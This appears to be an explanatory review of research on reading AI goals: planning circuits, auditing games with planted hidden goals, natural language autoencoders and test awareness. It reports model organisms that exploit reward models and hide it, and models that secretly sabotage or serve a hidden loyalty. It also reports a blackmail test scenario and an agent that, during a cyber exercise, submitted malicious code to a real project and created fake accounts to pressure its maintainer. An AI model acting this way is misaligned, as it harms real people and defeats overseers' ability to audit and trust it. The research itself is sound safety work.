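For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Another path leads from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

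The last step is essential because the graph describes a substitute for the model, which *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, calls a replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Each graph covers only one prompt. The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns, so the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another.

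### The maze and the cheese

An early attempt to redirect a trained agent used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a small area in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances were enough to predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for the length of the path.

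About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high values at the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected the agent's choice, they replaced the values in them with those from a run on another maze, a form of activation patching. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position, along with other information that affects the move.

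A stricter comparison in the paper's appendix gives stronger evidence for this second point. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on where the cheese was. Replacing 11 other channels changed the probabilities by about 0.6 per cent.

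The researchers then tried to choose the agent's destination. They raised a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that stage, at the position where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each correct step on the way to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean:

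path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even the higher score is modest, because an agent that took each correct step with a probability of 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a detour less than 3 per cent of the time. It was especially difficult to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

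In a further experiment, the researchers subtracted the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Removing this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. Removing it often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Removing the vector therefore seems to have hidden the cheese from the agent rather than weakened how strongly it sought cheese.

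The study found at least part of a target, but not what makes the agent approach cheese in the first place. The agent's tendency to head for the top-right corner is closer to a lasting goal, since it appeared in many mazes, with or without cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent further towards it, but subtracting the vector did not weaken the tendency.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

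In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid to get each one onto a marked square. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. A type of recurrent network called DRC plays the game well. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and its memory, which is laid out like the board, carries over from one move to the next. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a planner or a model of the game.

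Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a model-free agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes on the agent's internal activations. For each square of the board, some probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and others predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto it. Both kinds did far better than probes that used only the picture of the board. Put together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

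The routes also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In some levels, the decoded plan began with an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the plan became more accurate as the network kept computing. Extra time also helped the agent solve more levels, and this benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the decoded plans.

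To test whether the agent acts on its plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited its memory so that the squares on the short route registered as "never" and the start of the long route as the next step. They did not specify the rest of the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using randomly initialised probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

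| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied widely, and some worked quite often, but edits using the trained probes did better in every layer. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also changed to match the new route. A network that had only memorised a reaction to each position would not be expected to fill in the missing steps.

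### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to trace how a network of the same design makes its plans. They could read the plan without a probe because 59 of the memory's 96 channels record future movements. For example, a high value on a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

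A simplified case shows how a route forms. Suppose a box stands at the left end of a row and its target is at the right end:

1. The network raises the "push right" values beside the box and beside the target.
2. Each time the network updates its memory, fixed weights copy high values to neighbouring squares. One half of the route grows rightwards from the box and the other grows leftwards from the target, until they meet.
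3. If a wall blocks the row, the square in front of it gets a negative value. The same weights copy this value back towards the box, and the route fades.
4. If "push right" and "push down" are both active on the box's square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

Several experiments support this account. When the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the box channels directly made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on probes. For the channels that record the agent's own movements, direct edits worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and probe-based edits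 in 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probe-based edits did worse because the probes also relied on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not affect it.

The account also led to successful predictions. When the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its routes tended to fade on larger ones. Making the copying weights 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level. This is better evidence than another accurate probe would be, because the researchers used their explanation to choose which weights to change.

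This network has something close to a plan in Bratman's sense. It keeps its route from one move to the next, whereas the grid agent had to work out its route again at every step. The network also replaces the route when it meets an obstacle, and it can postpone part of the route. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels holds the second box's move until the first box has passed. The network then transfers the move to the channels that control immediate action.

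The network's goal is harder to locate. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They compare the values in its path channels to estimates of how good each move is. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so such estimates should fall as a route gets longer, but the channel values do not. The network chooses short routes because a short route usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses its rivals. The researchers used this knowledge to make it choose the longer of two routes. An investigator looking for a stored preference for short routes would not find one, even though the agent reliably behaves as if it had one.

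The same may be true of the goal of getting boxes onto targets. Some channels mark where the targets are, and the weights start routes there. Each weight links only nearby squares, and the purposeful behaviour comes from the combined effect of all the weights. A researcher could make another square register as a target, but there is no obvious place to enter a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart.

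### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

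The attribution graph led back from "rabbit" to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers suppressed both and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other words.

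Claude also adapted the rest of the line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing "rabbit" produced the line "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer compares the hunger to an animal. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the original researchers also injected a chosen word in 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not plan every rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed some of the features.

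The feature for "green" responds to the word in many contexts, not just when Claude is about to use it, so its activity alone would not show whether Claude was reading about something green or preparing to write the word. The evidence of a plan is that when the researchers changed the features, the words before the rhyme changed too. The plan is also short-lived, because it arises from the prompt's request for a couplet and is no longer needed when the line ends.

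### Do other language models plan ahead?

Outside researchers cannot repeat this experiment on Claude, because its weights are private. Those who have looked for similar planning in open-weight models disagree about how common it is, partly because they test for different things. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between activations that a probe can use to predict later text and places where changing the activations alters that text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a higher standard by requiring a representation that both causes a later word (forward planning) and makes the model write text that leads up to it (backward planning).

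In the simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", and should choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off its features for the planned word made it worse at this. In smaller models that had failed, making these features five times as strong often produced the right article. These smaller models seem to have had an early form of the mechanism but not used it consistently.

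Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, whereas they normally rhyme successfully about 60 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it more likely. With the boost still on, a model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after the second line it had originally written. This may be because, according to the attribution graphs, the model began the second line of most couplets with little preparation, detected that the line was about to end, and only then retrieved the sound it had to match.

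Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the difference in a model's activations between the ends of lines with two different rhymes, then added this average to the activations at the end of a new first line. One model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before the change, and with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it.

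The test for backward planning was to delete the first line and the final word and ask the model to finish what remained. "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", even for a reader who has not seen the first line. All 23 models restored a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

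The two tests probably differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept the boost on, and either could produce the rhyme regardless of the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test could detect even slight preparation. In one of their models, Gemma 2 9B, they also found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In one couplet, steering raised the score for "sun and rain" relative to "every trick" from −2.6 to 5.48. Patching only these two heads raised it to 4.61, achieving 89 per cent of the increase from steering. In four couplets, this share ranged from 59 to 93 per cent.

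These heads usually affect the choice of words only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features that prepared short phrases, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Both studies are therefore compatible with models that plan the last few words of a line but not the whole line. Part of the steering effect also has a simpler explanation. Changing activations at the last word of the first line may change which sound the model has registered there, and the model could still choose its own rhyme late.

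Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word there strongly affected the start of the next line, but not the rhyme at its end. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" fitted the poem's original rhyme.

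Jacopin then used activation patching instead of transcoders. Pairs of poems were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. When Jacopin replaced all the activations at the following line break with those from the other poem, the fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch. A difference this small could be due to chance. Jacopin thinks the result limits where the Claude finding applies but does not refute it.

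The patch left the last word of the third line untouched, so the model could still attend to it. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at that word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Jacopin's result is therefore good evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not store its rhyme at the line break. It is weaker evidence on whether the model prepares a rhyme from information stored elsewhere.

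### Could researchers give a network a new target?

These experiments raise the possibility of a more ambitious form of control. Suppose a capable network used a general search process to work out how to reach any target, and stored the target separately from that process. Researchers could then leave the search alone and replace the target with one that people had chosen, without needing to understand everything else the network had learned.

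Changing one activation could send the maze agent to a new place without retraining, which offers some encouragement. Mini and colleagues describe their edits as using the network's "internal motivational API", by analogy with the interface through which one program controls another. They could also combine edits to make the agent both ignore the cheese and head for the corner. The Sokoban network comes closer to the ideal because it has an identifiable search process that starts from marked targets.

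But neither network had a single, complete target that researchers could replace. The maze agent tracked the cheese in several parts of the network at once, and its attraction to the corner competed with any new destination. The kinds of target were also very limited. The maze channels can hold a position, the Sokoban channels can hold squares and directions, and Claude's features at the line break can hold a word. Redirecting an agent that hides failed tests would require a target like "the user knows the test results" in a form that the agent's search could use, and none of these studies found one.

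Language models may not have one general search process either. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing grammatical articles and completing couplets, and they suspect that models learn to plan separately for each common task. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions. Replacing the target in one of these mechanisms would not change the others.

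Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for comparable groups of features in programming and cooking and found none that would allow the same experiment. The paper suggests that rhymes have their own features because poems are common in training text. Models may also plan in other areas, but in a form that this method cannot detect.

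The evidence against a general search process comes from models that are small by the standards of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen and Maar and colleagues both found that planning became stronger with size, so larger models may have more general mechanisms. The type of training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan, because the model has to continue from its own choices. When a model learns to predict existing text, it always receives the correct previous words, even if it would have chosen badly.

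Attribution graphs would also have to change before they could reveal a hidden goal. The graph for the couplet traced back from a single word, "rabbit". A hidden goal might influence hundreds of ordinary sentences without any one word revealing it. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting instead from a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing what contributed to it. Few researchers have tried this.

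## How well do investigators uncover a goal planted in a model?

Researchers can test a method for finding hidden goals on a model organism that they have trained to pursue a goal and deny it when asked. In a blind audit, or auditing game, they give the model to investigators who do not know the goal, then compare the investigators' conclusions with the actual goal. Because the researchers chose the goal, they avoid much of the labelling problem that makes deception detectors hard to evaluate.

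### A model that exploits its grader

The best-known blind audit used a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2025. Its hidden goal was to exploit errors in reward models, which are automated graders that predict how highly people would rate an answer. For example, if a reward model scores recipes too highly when they contain chocolate, a language model can raise its score by adding chocolate to every recipe.

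*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Marks's team planted the goal in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included the bias for chocolate and a more dangerous one against advising users to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the motive that links dozens of odd behaviors, so noticing one of them, such as chocolate in an omelette, is not enough.

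*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four research teams that investigated the model found its hidden goal. People can therefore uncover such a goal, but four attempts are too few to establish which tools determined whether a team succeeded. Auditors also vary in skill, and none can repeat the investigation once they know the answer.

Anthropic therefore repeated the game with AI agents, which can start over any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so these figures may be too high.

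Interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning mattered most for winning. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the sparse autoencoder worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. Such a search would not help an investigator whose model had acquired its goal without any document describing it.

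### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a tool that might reveal such a goal without the training data. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives the target model's activations for one token at one layer, and describes them in English. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. The squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations is the reconstruction error:

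error = ‖original − rebuilt‖²

Both models learn from this error. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce it directly, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to label the activations or decide in advance what to look for.

The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as a share:

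variance explained = 1 − average error / average error from always guessing the mean activations

For example, if always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA gave an error of 0.15, the share would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached shares between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each token, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. To check whether the two models had still developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the descriptions seem to convey information mostly through their ordinary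 meaning.

The results can look like entries in the thought log that Chalmers proposed. For the couplet about the man who "had to grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced every rabbit reference in the description with a mouse equivalent, such as "cheese" for "carrots". They rebuilt activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to Claude's activations at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were garbled.

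### Invented details

The same description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading NLAs for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

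Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the source text, which contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of them. The descriptions still carried a good deal of information. A model that read only the descriptions correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the source's topic, grammar and other properties. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate.

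A claim that the text does not support may still describe the activations correctly, because a model can represent assumptions that are not in the text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one case before any plausible cue in the message. These references led researchers to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. A checker that looked only at the user's message would probably have counted "Russian" as an invention.

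Training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, so it does not remove false claims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description stating that the activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim alone is enough to identify the activations, deleting the second would not increase the reconstruction error. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the error only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

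Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually increased the error more than deleting a false one. But deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test the claims an investigator of intentions needs, which are about what the model was thinking or trying to do.

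The error can also fail to reward correct information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the activations are equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly narrows this to "left or right" does not help the reconstructor, because those two directions still average to zero. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations, which it can combine with the description. In three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in invented claims.

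### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

NLAs have attracted most attention for detecting when a model recognises that someone is testing it, which matters because a model may behave well only during the test. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

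Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they can also suspect one without mentioning it. One scenario from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one run the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

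Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the descriptions referred to a test. The rate of awareness exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions during programming and 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate for ordinary conversations on Claude's website was below 1 per cent.

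Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect that belief. The measure was generally higher on tests than in ordinary use. Adding or subtracting a direction for test awareness moved it up or down. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. In one rewrite, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory.

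These results show that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it is a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to all three changes. On SWE-bench, some descriptions named the benchmark, but a model can recognise a familiar set of problems without suspecting that anyone is judging its honesty. A better experiment would keep the artificial wording and vary how much reason the model had to think the situation was real.

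A low reading is also weak evidence that a model suspects nothing. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The 50 random tokens often fell outside the short passage in which the model mentioned a test, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not mention a test.

### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to repeat the audit of Marks's model. They chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original audit. They trained the NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents.

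Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic, agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to display one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and applied the NLA to the answer. Some of the resulting descriptions labelled the habit as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected this habit with the others.

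Even with an NLA, agents failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. Success also depended on choosing the right layer. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network described individual biases but did not mention reward models. When agents could search only the first-stage training text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the NLA gave them no advantage.

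The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out this hidden knowledge. A mention of reward models could therefore come from the activations or from the verbaliser's own weights. Which one it came from matters little to an auditor looking for leads, but a great deal to anyone who claims that the model was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate.

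A related problem is that a verbaliser may merely rewrite the text around a token, and researchers have tried to rule this out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The three models built from each original received identical prompts, so the prompts could not reveal which word each had learned. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the retrained model's and describes the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the model did not have to write anything for the word to be recovered. The method did worse than the best existing ways of comparing models at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned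 after narrow training.

### Questioning the model or reading its activations

AuditBench compares many auditing tools on the same set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all.

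An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct. Black-box tools work only with text, while white-box tools read or change the model's internals. The table shows some of the results.

| Additional tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
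| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer from given opening words, with varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, another language model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made the agent slightly less successful with models that had the stronger training.

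Part of the problem was that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence well. One model wrote programs that passed their tests by storing the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty created false leads, because models often confessed to faults they did not have. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools, so the ranking may change.

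The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One model criticised proposed regulation of AI. In the version trained on documents and less strongly trained against confessing, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Two of the black-box methods succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped to reveal this. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

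*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports higher success on AuditBench than any black-box or white-box method. An introspection adapter is a small set of additional weights trained to make a model report the behaviours it has learned. Using one requires access to the model's weights, but the resulting evidence is still the model's self-report.

Questioning a model can fail completely to reveal a planted goal if the goal is narrow enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with a secret loyalty to a particular party. Auditors using five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty unless they knew whom the model served, even if they knew the condition that activated it. Open hostility is easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models,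 identified all three that would sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their aims, so the result is weak evidence about models that do.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

The tools did less well on behaviour that had arisen in ordinary training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and changes the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model made a programming error because a function's parameter names were misleading.

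They then gave another AI agent the original transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers had chosen these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents without them.

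The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but both were normally already visible in the transcript. The outputs almost never identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour. An NLA helped with the programming error because its output described the model as generating a number between a minimum and a maximum. Misleading or incomplete outputs in other cases cancelled out such gains.

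Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices. Karvonen and colleagues note that a more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer internal representation. Investigators could also check these causes directly by rerunning the model, whereas they mainly use internal tools when they have no such check. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that investigators who can find planted goals can also find goals that nobody planted.

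### Are planted goals easier to find?

One reason for doubt is that retraining a model for a single purpose changes a small, readable part of its representations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a goal that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Marks's model was also unusual because its training documents named its motive and listed its habits, so an NLA could use an existing label. A model that gradually learned to please its grader might have no such label.

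*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that the way researchers plant a behaviour also affects which tools can find it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of that study's models, all based on the same small language model. They used the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a network into scores for possible next tokens. It revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. Two models each showed their planted behaviour in 71 per cent of cases, but one could no longer hold an ordinary conversation without repeating itself. Tests on planted goals can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better.

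Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the retrained model's weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × retrained weights

At q = 1, the model keeps the full planted behaviour and any damage from training. Lower values restore more of the original model but weaken the behaviour, so researchers can look for a value that preserves enough of the original model and the behaviour. A model made this way has more natural speech and general abilities, but its goal is still one that somebody chose and could describe in advance.

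### A topic or an aim?

Even a correct description of what a model represents may not show what it is trying to achieve. In the replay of Marks's audit, an agent won if it established that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. But the model could know this without using it to choose its answers. It might add chocolate out of habit and separately have learned that reward models favour it. Karvonen and colleagues also note that investigators often examine activations after a model has acted, when a representation of past deception may look like an intention to deceive.

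One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing an aim. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in NLA descriptions, so the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" there and used the difference between the original and edited descriptions to steer the model. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers as the answer, this effect is harder to explain as promoting a word than the switch from "rabbit" to "mouse".

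The experiment supports the claim that information about the reward influenced Claude's choice, but Šekrst and Geld argue that the edited state could be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain answer rather than a belief. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, and doing the same with Marks's model could clarify what it was aiming at. If researchers convinced it that reward models no longer favour chocolate and it stopped adding chocolate to recipes, this would be evidence that it had been pursuing a high score. If it kept adding chocolate, the auditors might have found only where the habit came from.

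## What have these methods shown after real misbehaviour?

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real people and companies during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody had planted a goal in these models, so investigators had no correct answer to check their conclusions against. They had to work out whether a model had mistaken a real target for part of its test or had attacked it knowing it was real. The distinction matters because, as Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog, a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway.

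### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise that asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

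The actions alone reveal part of the motive. Mythos 5 used the fake accounts to get its code accepted, which was a step towards the flag. The accounts would have served no purpose if the maintainer had been certain to accept the code anyway, so by Ward and colleagues' test the model intended them to put pressure on the maintainer. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

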